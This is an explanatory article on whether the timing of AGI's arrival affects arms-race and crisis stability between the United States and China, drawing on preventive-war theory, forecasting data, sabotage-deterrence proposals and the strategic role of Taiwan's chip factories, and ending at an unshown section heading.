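# Does the arrival date of AGI change the stability of an arms race?

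## What AGI timing and arms-race stability mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. A few researchers maintain that it already exists, but most expect it within years or decades. In this field, a "timeline" is a forecast of how long AGI will take to arrive. AGI could give its owner great economic and military power, so specialists in international security ask whether its arrival date changes the risks of war between rival states, of a race in which developers drop their safeguards, and of deliberate misuse. They disagree, and this matters in practice because governments and companies can choose to speed up AI development or slow it down.

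### Basic terms

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Its editors let each contributor define AGI, and observed that most had in mind a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. Payroll software does one office job, whereas an AGI could learn any job in the office, including the lawyer's or the engineer's, as a capable recruit would.

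Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's strongest players at the board game Go. A superintelligence would also outperform people in this way in science, persuasion and military planning. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that the gap between such a system and people might resemble the gap between people and frogs.

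Arms-race stability means that neither side gains by speeding up its build-up in response to the other. Missile defence threatened this stability in the 1960s. A shield around one superpower's cities gave the other a reason to build enough extra missiles to get through, which then gave the first a reason to build a bigger shield. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 weakened the incentive by restricting the shields on both sides.

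Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a confrontation. Bombers parked on open airfields in the 1950s undermined it, since a government that feared a surprise attack had a reason to launch them before losing them. Missile submarines reduced that pressure because an enemy could not easily find them. An arms race can continue even when crisis stability holds. Through much of the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union kept adding warheads, although neither could expect to disarm the other with a first strike.

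A preventive attack is made for fear that the rival will be stronger later, whereas a pre-emptive attack is made in the belief that the rival is about to strike. American officials considered a preventive attack in 1963 and 1964, when they discussed destroying China's nuclear plants before China could test a bomb. President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first weapon in October 1964.

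The security dilemma, described by the political scientist Robert Jervis, underlies all of these. Steps that a state takes for its own safety can make other states feel less safe, and they respond in kind. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who contributed to the RAND collection, traces the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to this dilemma, combined with deep uncertainty about the other side's capabilities and intentions. She thinks AI makes the dilemma worse in one respect, because inspectors and satellites can count missiles but can't easily see progress in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Rendall and colleagues add that two governments could look at the same evidence about AI, disagree about who is stronger, and enter a war each expecting to win.

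### Five meanings of "timing"

People who ask whether AGI will come soon or late may have any of several quantities in mind.

The arrival date is the year someone actually builds AGI. It determines how long researchers have to make such systems safe and how long governments have to write rules. Nobody knows the date beforehand, so until then it can affect a decision to attack or to race only through people's beliefs about it.

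The expected date is when people believe AGI will arrive, and for decisions about war, the expectations of heads of government and their advisers matter most. Karl Mueller, another of the RAND contributors, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whatever its real state. Expected dates can change quickly. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind, estimated in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, in May 2026 that it would arrive around 2030, and in October 2026 that it would arrive in 2028 or 2029. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that other outlets give different figures for his earlier estimates. Hassabis has also acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public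 take the technology seriously, so a stated date is an imperfect guide even to what the speaker thinks.

Takeoff speed is how fast AI improves from roughly human level to far beyond it. A feedback loop could make takeoff fast, with AI speeding up AI research and the resulting better AI speeding it up further. On Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public, the median forecast in October 2026 was 28.1 months from the first "weakly general" AI to superintelligence, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from about eight months to nearly ten years. The AI forecaster Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a naive extrapolation of current trends gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Sceptics answer that new ideas must still go through procurement, production and everyday use, which all move more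 slowly than software.

The lead is the distance between the front-runner and its nearest rival. A lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals is called a decisive strategic advantage. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that commentators seldom say on which capability a country leads, by how much, or for how long. A country might have the best AI model for mathematics while its rival uses AI in more factories. The same lead in months can also mean very different gaps in capability. If the pace of progress doubles, a six-month lead becomes as large a gap in capability as a one-year lead was before.

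Finally, timing can mean the length of the uncertain period before arrival, when rivals know that AGI may be near but cannot tell how near anyone is. Kreps calls this period the "pre-AGI zone" and assumes in her argument that full AGI is 15 to 30 years off. The period could end before AGI arrives, if developers let others watch their progress, or after, if a developer builds AGI and keeps it secret.

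Two hypothetical cases show that these quantities can vary independently. In the first, a company builds AGI in 2028, when most governments had expected it in the 2040s and had no plans to attack anyone over it. A rival catches up within four months. Improving the system requires scarce chips and slow laboratory experiments, so superintelligence takes another seven years. The period of uncertainty is short because few people in power had doubted that AGI was far off.

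In the other case, AGI arrives in 2040. Since 2027, leaders on both sides have believed it was two years away, and each time the date passed they postponed it by two more years. They have spent thirteen years watching each other's data centres. When AGI comes, its developer is three years ahead and reaches superintelligence in five months. Although this arrival is late, it brings nearly every pressure that people associate with an early one.

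In practice, these quantities will probably be correlated, because they share causes. The feedback loop that could bring AGI by 2028 would also tend to make the takeoff fast. Leaders see some of the same evidence as forecasters, so they usually expect AGI sooner as it gets closer. An early arrival also leaves less time for a long period of uncertainty, unless the developer hides what it has. The size of the lead fits this pattern least well, because faster progress widens the gap in capability but theft or copying can close it.

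### Pace and forecasts in late 2026

The most detailed outside measurement of the current pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. From mid-August to late October 2026, its staff examined internal data and interviewed employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that the scores of Anthropic's models on a composite of capability tests have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

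Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying that details would give others "a road map" for going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

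Another common yardstick is the time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, often 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would need. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the time horizon's doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, or six- to eightfold growth a year.

Progress looks slower in figures from ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI inside their own companies. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could handle with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks had implied. Naam attributes this gap to benchmarks favouring tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong. METR's estimate for Anthropic also concerns well-specified tasks, so both findings could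 be correct. It is still unclear which better predicts AGI.

Forecasts of the date differ by more than twenty years. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a series of milestones instead of AGI as a single event. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, is its latest revision. Metaculus runs separate questions on a weaker and a stronger form of general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of prediction. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean commentary on how to grade such forecasts, gives the panel's definition and median.

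| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
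| Metaculus, October 2026 | Weakly general AI: one system, not a bundle of specialised ones, that passes a fixed list of tests | Median September 2027; middle half September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | General AI: passes a very hard Turing test, assembles a model car, scores highly on knowledge and coding tests | Median November 2030; middle half March 2028 to October 2036 |
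| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 (Lee) | AI that outdoes top-tenth professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 |

Longterm Wiki describes the tests for Metaculus's stronger question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to name the year AGI would arrive, assuming it arrives before 2100, so 2050 is not quite the panel's unconditional forecast.

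Forecasts of AGI's arrival vary partly because definitions differ. A December 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers by the group AI Impacts, described in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), shows how much wording can affect the answers. The researchers gave an even chance that machines would perform every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but put the same odds on machines being able to automate every occupation by 2098. The organisers could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

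Differences in definition do not fully explain the gap between the forecasts, though. The institute's panel gave a date some twenty years later than Metaculus's stronger question, even though that question requires a robot's dexterity and the panel left out physical work altogether. But the panel's definition demands a greater breadth of professional work, and its members answered months before METR's findings appeared. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored various groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a weak reason to treat 2050 as late, since 18 months of AI progress may be little guide to when machines can fill whole professions.

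The earliest forecasts also have weaknesses. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's timelines only slightly in August. The jump to 2027 came less than three months later, and its largest single cause was METR's partly redacted report. Even under the group's most aggressive earlier model, the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November had been less than 4%. The new methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher, but the forecasters warned that they had published in haste and might have made modelling errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*,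 Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia.

A government can therefore find respectable support for planning on AGI arriving in 2027 or in 2050, so two rival governments could make defensible plans based on dates more than 20 years apart.

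### Whether the United States and China are racing

An American company leads on public measures of AI capability, by a small margin. In late October 2026, the analysis firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 55 on its index of model capability, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, while the leading models of OpenAI and Google both scored 53. Moonshot promised to release Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, which means anyone could download, run and alter its trained parameters.

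Such rankings cover only models that outsiders can test. METR credited unreleased systems with Anthropic's acceleration, so the American lead may be larger than the index suggests. The United States also has far more computing infrastructure. Bauschard cites estimates that it has more than ten times as many data centres as China, but warns that sources define a data centre differently.

None of this establishes whether the two states are racing to superintelligence, but many American officials and executives talk as if they are. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because a Chinese lead would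 gravely endanger democracies.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the race exists in this form. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find that China, at least in public, doesn't talk or act like a state trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. They add that the US government has acted inconsistently, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

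There is good evidence that Chinese and American companies compete closely over AI models. The evidence for a Chinese state programme aimed at superintelligence is much weaker, though a secret programme would leave little public trace. Metaculus forecasters gave an 87% chance that the first group to develop AGI will belong to a for-profit corporation and an 11% chance that it will belong to a government project. Competition between companies could also become a race between states. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans persuade themselves that it already is.

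Two contributors to the RAND collection give opposite answers on how the timing of AGI affects this rivalry. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues that the danger is speed, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. Kreps sees the danger in prolonged uncertainty, because states that cannot tell how far a rival has progressed are more likely to misjudge it.

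## When a near arrival date gives a rival a reason to attack first

Brundage and Kreps both fear that a contest over AGI could end in war. Such a war could start, for example, with a preventive attack on a rival that is about to become much stronger. Political scientists developed a theory of these attacks well before governments began to consider AGI. In that theory, the number of years until the shift in power matters less than how large and fast the shift will be, and whether the side that would become weaker can see it coming.

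### Why a rising state cannot simply promise restraint

War destroys lives and property, so two governments that could foresee its result would usually both do better to agree to a similar settlement without fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why they sometimes fight anyway. To get better terms, each side may hide its real strength or resolve, which leads the other to miscalculate. Or both sides may know everything relevant and still be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both reasons to AI and claims that the second in particular creates a significant risk of war before one state reaches superintelligence.

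Preventive war comes from the second problem. A rising state would like to promise that it won't use its future strength to demand more. But once it is stronger it will have a reason to break the promise, and no court or police force can make a state keep its word. The declining state therefore weighs fighting now, while it might win, against having to accept a worse peace later.

A rival may have reason to attack first if it fears losing bargaining power, even if it does not expect an invasion. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, nobody expected it to go on to invade the United States. In Fearon's reading, the United States fought to stop Iraq from gaining great bargaining power over oil. Similarly, a Chinese government that never expected an American attack might still fear that a United States with AGI could dictate the terms of trade or settle the status of Taiwan for good.

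Fearon's main historical case is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Germany could not have relied on that promise, because a stronger Russia could push harder there and Austria would have to give way. Fearon doubts that this fear produced the war by itself. When the crisis began, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Their fear of later Russian strength made them more willing to risk war in a crisis that had started over something else. If AGI follows this pattern, a near arrival date is more likely to make governments reckless in an existing dispute than to cause an attack where there was no dispute.

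Better information doesn't remove the problem. In Fearon's model, the two sides agree about who is stronger now and who will be stronger later, and the attack happens partly because they agree. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in 1939, which grew more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims. Openness about AI progress could therefore calm a rival that had overestimated the danger, but it would confirm the fears of one that had judged it correctly.

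Powell also showed that preventive wars, pre-emptive wars and wars over strategically valuable land share a mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. Fighting becomes rational when the shift within a single period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. If governments care almost as much about the future as about the present, the declining state does better to attack when the rise in its rival's chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of the disputed goods that would survive a war, is larger than the fraction that the war would destroy.

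If a war would destroy a fifth of what the two states are fighting over, a shift in power of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause it. If the war would destroy half, the shift would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. The length of a "period", roughly the time governments need to strike a new bargain or mount an attack, also matters. The rising state can make up for a slow shift with concessions each year, but if the whole shift comes at once, even handing over everything in the last year before it may be too little.

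### A worked illustration

Fearon's model can be stretched to cover several years of waiting. The numbers below are invented, and they illustrate the logic without predicting anything. Two states dispute something worth 1 a year to whoever controls all of it, such as influence over a region. Five quantities describe the declining state's position:

- p is its chance of winning a war now.
- s is the fall in that chance when its rival gets AGI.
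- k is the yearly equivalent of what the war would cost it.
- d is the yearly discount factor. At 0.9, a benefit next year is worth 90% of the same benefit today.
- T is the number of years until AGI arrives.

If the declining state attacks, it can expect p − k a year from then on. If it waits, the best its rival can offer is everything until AGI arrives. After that the rival needs to offer only what the declining state could expect from a war in its weakened condition, which is p − s − k. Attacking beats even this generous offer when

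d^T > (1 − p + k) / (1 − p + k + s)

With p = 0.5, s = 0.4, k = 0.1 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.6, and the condition holds when T is under about 4.8 years. An attack is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a year. If the declining state waits, it gets 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0 after AGI arrives. Controlling everything for four years and then getting nothing is worth as much as 0.34 a year for ever, which is less than 0.4, so attacking is better. With five years the value rises to 0.41, and waiting is better.

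The limit moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Assumption changed | Attacking beats waiting if AGI is nearer than |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8 years |
| AGI shifts the odds half as much (s = 0.2) | 2.7 years |
| War costs twice as much (k = 0.2) | 3.4 years |
| War costs five times as much (k = 0.5) | Never |
| The declining state starts out stronger (p = 0.7) | 6.6 years |
| Leaders care more about the future (d = 0.95) | 10 years |
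| The rival concedes only half of the disputed goods until AGI arrives | 15.3 years |

(The two rows with costlier wars allow for the fact that nobody can take more than everything from the declining state, so its income after AGI cannot fall below zero.)

A state that knew exactly when AGI would arrive, and was receiving full concessions, would do best to enjoy them and attack just before that date, so the 4.8 years do not mark when an attack becomes likely. But leaders don't know the date, and a state that waits risks AGI arriving before it attacks. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year and the other numbers stay as before, attacking at once is better than waiting whenever that chance is above one in six a year. If the rival concedes only half of the disputed goods, the threshold drops to about 3% a year.

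The speed of the shift can matter more than its date. Suppose the declining state's chances fall by the same 0.4, but evenly over the ten years after AGI arrives, as would happen if takeoff were slow. Then no single year's loss is big enough to justify an attack, provided the rising state concedes enough along the way, starting with about three-quarters of the disputed goods in the first year. In this example, the same is true if the fall is spread over any period of seven years or more. By this measure, AGI that arrives next year and transforms armies over a decade could be less dangerous than AGI that arrives in 2045 and transforms them within months.

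### What a later date would change

If AGI will shift the balance of power just as much and as quickly whenever it arrives, delaying it only postpones the danger, unless something happens in the meantime to reduce it. In the example, a state expecting AGI in 2040 would have little reason to attack in 2027, but in 2039 it would have as much reason as it would have had in 2027 under the earlier arrival date.

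The extra years could lower s, the shift in power. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that when a technology spreads gradually, other states can develop it too and stay roughly level. The years could raise k, because a state that fears for its nuclear forces can use the time to hide more of them, making an attack on it more damaging to the attacker. They could also lower p, the attacker's prospects, if the other state spreads its data centres over more sites. Relations between the two governments might also improve. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, finds it odd that people who forecast dramatic technical change assume that hostility between the United States and China will stay as it is. He expects both countries to change leaders before AGI arrives.

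A rising state could also use the time to give away some of its advantage. Fearon noted in 1995 that it can have an incentive to share its new strength, since doing so may save it from attack. European powers did something similar when they gained territory and then let their rivals take some as compensation. For AI, Mueller mentions joint development by American and Chinese firms. Such sharing needs trust and inspection, which are hard to arrange in two or three years.

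More time can also make things worse. The gap between the leader and its rival could widen, raising s. Powell describes another cause of war that depends directly on duration. A state that must pay for large forces every year to deter an enemy may eventually prefer one attempt to eliminate the threat. A thirteen-year standoff between two governments that each think AGI is two years away, as in the second hypothetical case above, would carry this yearly expense.

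At the other extreme, AGI could arrive so suddenly that a rival learns of it only after the developer has turned it into military power, when it is too late to attack first. But the developer is safe from such an attack only if the rival did not foresee a sudden arrival. A government that knows it may get no warning has a reason to act on weak evidence, such as an unexplained rise in a laboratory's electricity use, and may attack a project that was years from success.

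A rival may also have time to attack after AGI exists. Fearon, writing again in 2025 in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that turning a brilliant idea into a usable weapon takes engineering, factories and military training. Mueller likewise assumes that armies and economies will need more than a few years to absorb AGI. If they are right, a rival could wait until it has seen the system before attacking, and the dangerous period might begin when AGI arrives instead of ending then. A fast takeoff would shorten this interval, but building things would still take time.

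The leader could have its own reason to attack during this interval. The standard models of Fearon and Powell predict that a rising state keeps the peace while its power grows. Monteiro and Debs (2018) object in *An Economic Theory of War* that some weak but rising states have gone to war, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War. And a state that has just built AGI may no longer see itself as rising. If it expects its rival to catch up, its advantage is at its peak, and it takes the declining state's place in the example. Its decision then depends on when the rival builds AGI. With a 90% chance of winning now and the other numbers unchanged, it would prefer attacking to waiting if the rival were less than about ten years behind.

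### Whether nuclear-armed states would attack

Katzke and Futerman use the theory to argue against a US race to superintelligence. They say the case for racing assumes that the first state to succeed will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But if China's government believes this too, it must see an American project as a threat to its survival, and it has a reason to attack before the project is finished. It might choose a limited cyber or conventional attack, hoping the war would stay limited too.

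Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if one of three things were true. Its rivals might not have grasped the importance of superintelligence, in which case they would not be racing and America would have much less reason to race. America might hide how far it had got, which they think unlikely because outsiders can watch power use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or its rivals might expect to win, which would require a race so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Spying doesn't solve the problem, because if spies can get into the project, rivals can copy its work and keep pace, and if they can't, rivals have more reason to use force.

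This is a strong argument against anyone who holds both assumptions, but Katzke and Futerman do not try to prove that either is true. Someone can also want to race because AGI would bring a large advantage short of dominance. That might justify spending heavily on computers without coming near to justifying a war. With Powell's numbers, a shift of 20 points would be worth competing over but would not cause a war that destroyed a fifth of the disputed goods. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which the runners-up in a race to very powerful AI regularly resorted to direct military conflict, since a state that has fallen behind may see the leader's system as a threat to its existence. The game is weak evidence about what governments would do, because its players didn't risk losing their cities.

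Real leaders face that risk, and Fearon argues in a 2025 chapter that AGI won't remove it. His example is North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Before 1945, the stronger side usually won a conflict between two great powers. A conflict between nuclear powers is closer to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid the side with the larger army. AGI would change this only if it let its owner destroy nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike, or stop nearly all of them in flight.

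Fearon thinks a successful disarming strike and a reliable missile defence are both unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, and nobody could test the plan in advance. Decoys would cheaply increase the number of targets. Cyberattacks on command systems would probably have only a temporary effect, and governments can protect those systems by cutting them off from outside networks. If defences made a country's missiles unreliable, it might smuggle small bombs into enemy cities or hide them on the seabed. Russia's worries about American missile defence, and America's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, seem to have contributed to Russia's work on a long-range nuclear torpedo.

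He makes an exception for mind control, conceding that he would not know what to do if AGI could reliably brainwash generals or whole populations. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more doubtful that anyone can set such limits in advance. They compare people who speculate about how superintelligence might defeat a nuclear deterrent to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is fair for superintelligence in the distant future but less persuasive for the first years after AGI arrives, when even a brilliant planner would have to build its sensors and missiles in ordinary factories.

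In the worked example, Fearon's argument bears on two quantities. Nuclear weapons keep s small, because a state that can still destroy cities does not lose all its bargaining power when its rival gets AGI. They also make k very large, and when k reaches 0.5 an attack never pays. Fearon says that his argument does not depend critically on how soon AGI arrives, although he finds it plausible that a shorter timeline would be more destabilising because of panic and malicious use. (He worries more about AGI putting weapons of mass destruction into many hands than about a great-power attack.)

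His argument does depend on how quickly countermeasures arrive. He accepts that AGI could make a first strike against today's forces somewhat more likely to succeed. The threatened state would respond by hiding its weapons better, and how soon it succeeded would depend on politics and organisation. Submarines take years to build, so if AGI arrived in 2028 and improved missile targeting within months, the threatened state might feel exposed for several years. Fearon still thinks a planned strike is unlikely in that period. He sees more danger in a crisis where each side fears the other is about to shoot. According to his 1995 article, no peaceful settlement can hold if striking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than both sides' combined costs of war, because someone will always gain by breaking it. Smaller first-strike advantages still narrow the range of settlements that both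 sides would keep.

Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe, and a leader might believe that AGI can disarm a nuclear power even if it cannot. Leaders who think they are about to lose everything sometimes start wars they will probably lose, as Japan's did in 1941. Mueller therefore advises the front-runner not to exaggerate AGI's military power when its rival already feels insecure. He admits that the American government has little control over this, since companies attract investment by talking up AGI.

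False beliefs can cause wars, but a leader who believes AGI will be all-powerful would also have to believe that an attack would stop the rival's project and that the rival would not answer with nuclear weapons. Leaders have had decades to think about nuclear retaliation, but they have only forecasts about AGI. A government that feared for its deterrent could also hide more warheads, which is far safer than attacking. Mueller himself expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, because they would so obviously be destructive. He also notes that China might prefer to let America build AGI first, steal what it can and then put the technology to better use, in which case an attack would be counterproductive.

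Rendall and colleagues also argue that policymakers may not fear superintelligence enough to fight over it, because they have no experience of it and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They add that cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and that bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power. They find it hard to imagine either country bombing the other's data centres to stop an activity that looks harmless, and they cite Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack in support. Mueller uses the same paper to raise the possibility that a state that already has AGI might attack to keep its advantage.

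The doubt about feasibility weakens the worked example, which assumes that an attacker who wins settles the dispute permanently. Destroying some computers would delay the rival by months or a few years. Its researchers would still know what they had learned, and their government would now be an enemy. Such an attack is worth much less than 0.4 a year, and the limit of 4.8 years shrinks accordingly.

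Leaders who doubt that AI could give a rival a decisive strategic advantage have less reason to attack first, but they may change their minds. Rendall and colleagues think that governments might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining such an advantage, as the United States accepted one in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely if it became evident that the rival's leading AI systems were improving themselves explosively. Leaders may therefore ignore the subject for years and become alarmed only shortly before a rival gains the advantage. A five-year takeoff would give them time to check the evidence and negotiate, but in a five-month takeoff they might not be convinced until their last chance to act was passing or had already passed.

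A deliberate nuclear or large conventional attack to stop AGI therefore looks unlikely in the near term. Covert attacks are a more realistic concern. Mueller lists possible methods from cyberattacks and sabotage to the assassination of researchers, and points out that threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. Small attacks involve much smaller losses than open war, so k is low and even a modest shift in power could justify one. But they also tend to achieve less, and the victim may respond with a larger attack.

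### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists would rather use the threat of sabotage than try to remove it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. They argued that a state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try. They called the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

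In terms of the preventive-war model, the proposal tries to prevent the large shift in power that would give the declining state a reason to fight. It also gives that state a less destructive option than war. The rising state can't credibly promise restraint, but its rival can enforce restraint if the rising state's data centres remain vulnerable. Mueller discusses this vulnerability as a possible form of reassurance, but doubts that America could easily arrange it, since its AI infrastructure is large and has many duplicates, and private companies own most of it.

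All of this depends on warning time. The rival's spies must notice the dangerous project and convince their leaders, who must choose a response while sabotage can still work. A slow takeoff gives the rival time for several attempts, starting with mild ones, but a fast takeoff may allow only one, which gives the rival a strong reason to use its most destructive option first. The proposal looks safer than war because it allows gradual escalation, but that is possible mainly when AI progresses slowly, and gradual escalation is less needed then.

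Critics have questioned several parts of the scheme, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in their reply, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. One problem, which Rendall and colleagues point out, is that nobody knows whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI programme. Suppose that each successful attack sets the leader back six months. One attack would erase a four-month lead, but erasing a three-year lead would take six, and the victim would repair its defences after each one. The threat of sabotage is therefore weakest when the leader is furthest ahead, which is also when the rival has most to fear. A near arrival date makes this worse if it leaves no time for repeated attacks.

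Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr published another critique at RAND. Mueller borrows its comparison with chess, in which a state losing the AI race might gladly give up a rook to capture its opponent's queen. If China's AI programme were far behind America's, the threat of losing its own data centres might not deter it from attacking American ones. The two sides' vulnerabilities are unequal, whereas they are roughly equal when each can destroy the other's cities. The imbalance grows as the leader approaches AGI, so the threat of retaliation in kind would deter least in the final months.

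David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed changes that the scheme would need in order to meet the conditions for deterrence. One requirement is that both sides know what will trigger sabotage. In his RAND chapter, Miles Brundage supports threats, even military threats in extreme cases, against states that break clearly defined and agreed safety standards. He distinguishes these from a pre-emptive strike, which a state might launch partly because no such standards exist. States have to agree on the standards before a crisis, and Brundage notes that past arms-control agreements with inspections took years to negotiate and put into practice. If AGI arrives in 2028, a government may have to guess which training run its rival would consider intolerable.

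A distant arrival date would give states time to agree on triggers, but also time to undermine the threat of sabotage. Companies could spread their computers over more sites, harden them against attack or put them underground. Mueller recommends some of these precautions because they discourage preventive attack and pose little threat to anyone. But a country can't protect its AI industry so well that sabotage fails and also leave it exposed enough to reassure its rivals, and a country that is ahead will probably choose protection.

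### Taiwan's chip factories

A conflict over AGI might start in Taiwan, which China claims and the United States arms. Rendall and colleagues note that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which AI systems require, and they think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war.

Fearon argued in a 1995 article that some of the things states bargain over are themselves sources of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded a few tiny islands from Finland, and the Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Both countries would have been better off without the war that followed. Taiwan is a similar case because of its chip factories. If controlling the chip supply brings AGI sooner, any concession over Taiwan would also weaken the conceding side in every later dispute, which makes compromise harder. Fearon's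 later work on his model suggests that war follows only if the territory cannot be traded in small pieces that shift power gradually. Sovereignty over Taiwan cannot be divided this way, although chip contracts can.

The arrival date affects both sides' incentives more directly in Taiwan than in most other places. The chips for an AGI built in 2028 will come from factories that already exist, because new ones take years to build. A government that expects AGI that soon will therefore care a great deal about keeping Taiwan's output, or denying it to its rival. If AGI is twenty years away, America and its allies can build factories elsewhere, and Taiwan becomes less important to the race. China can use the same years to develop its own chip industry. That would make it less anxious about being cut off, but also less worried about destroying Taiwan's factories in a war.

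AGI could also change the fighting itself. American forces in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and Fearon thinks better targeting from AGI might help China disable them at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He believes the United States can protect them with methods like those used to protect nuclear weapons, such as submarines and mobile launchers, and that AGI will probably favour defenders in the end, because attackers have to cross open ground. But he accepts that the order of events matters, and that defenders would benefit from time to build and adjust. The danger would be greatest if China obtained the targeting system while America's new launchers were still on order.

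Mueller warns that even in a war over Taiwan that had nothing to do with AI, either side might strike the other's AI industry to weaken its opponent or force it to give way. Leaders who would never bomb a data centre in peacetime might do so during a war, especially if they thought AGI was only a year or two away.

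## How the time left changes the incentive to race and to drop safeguards

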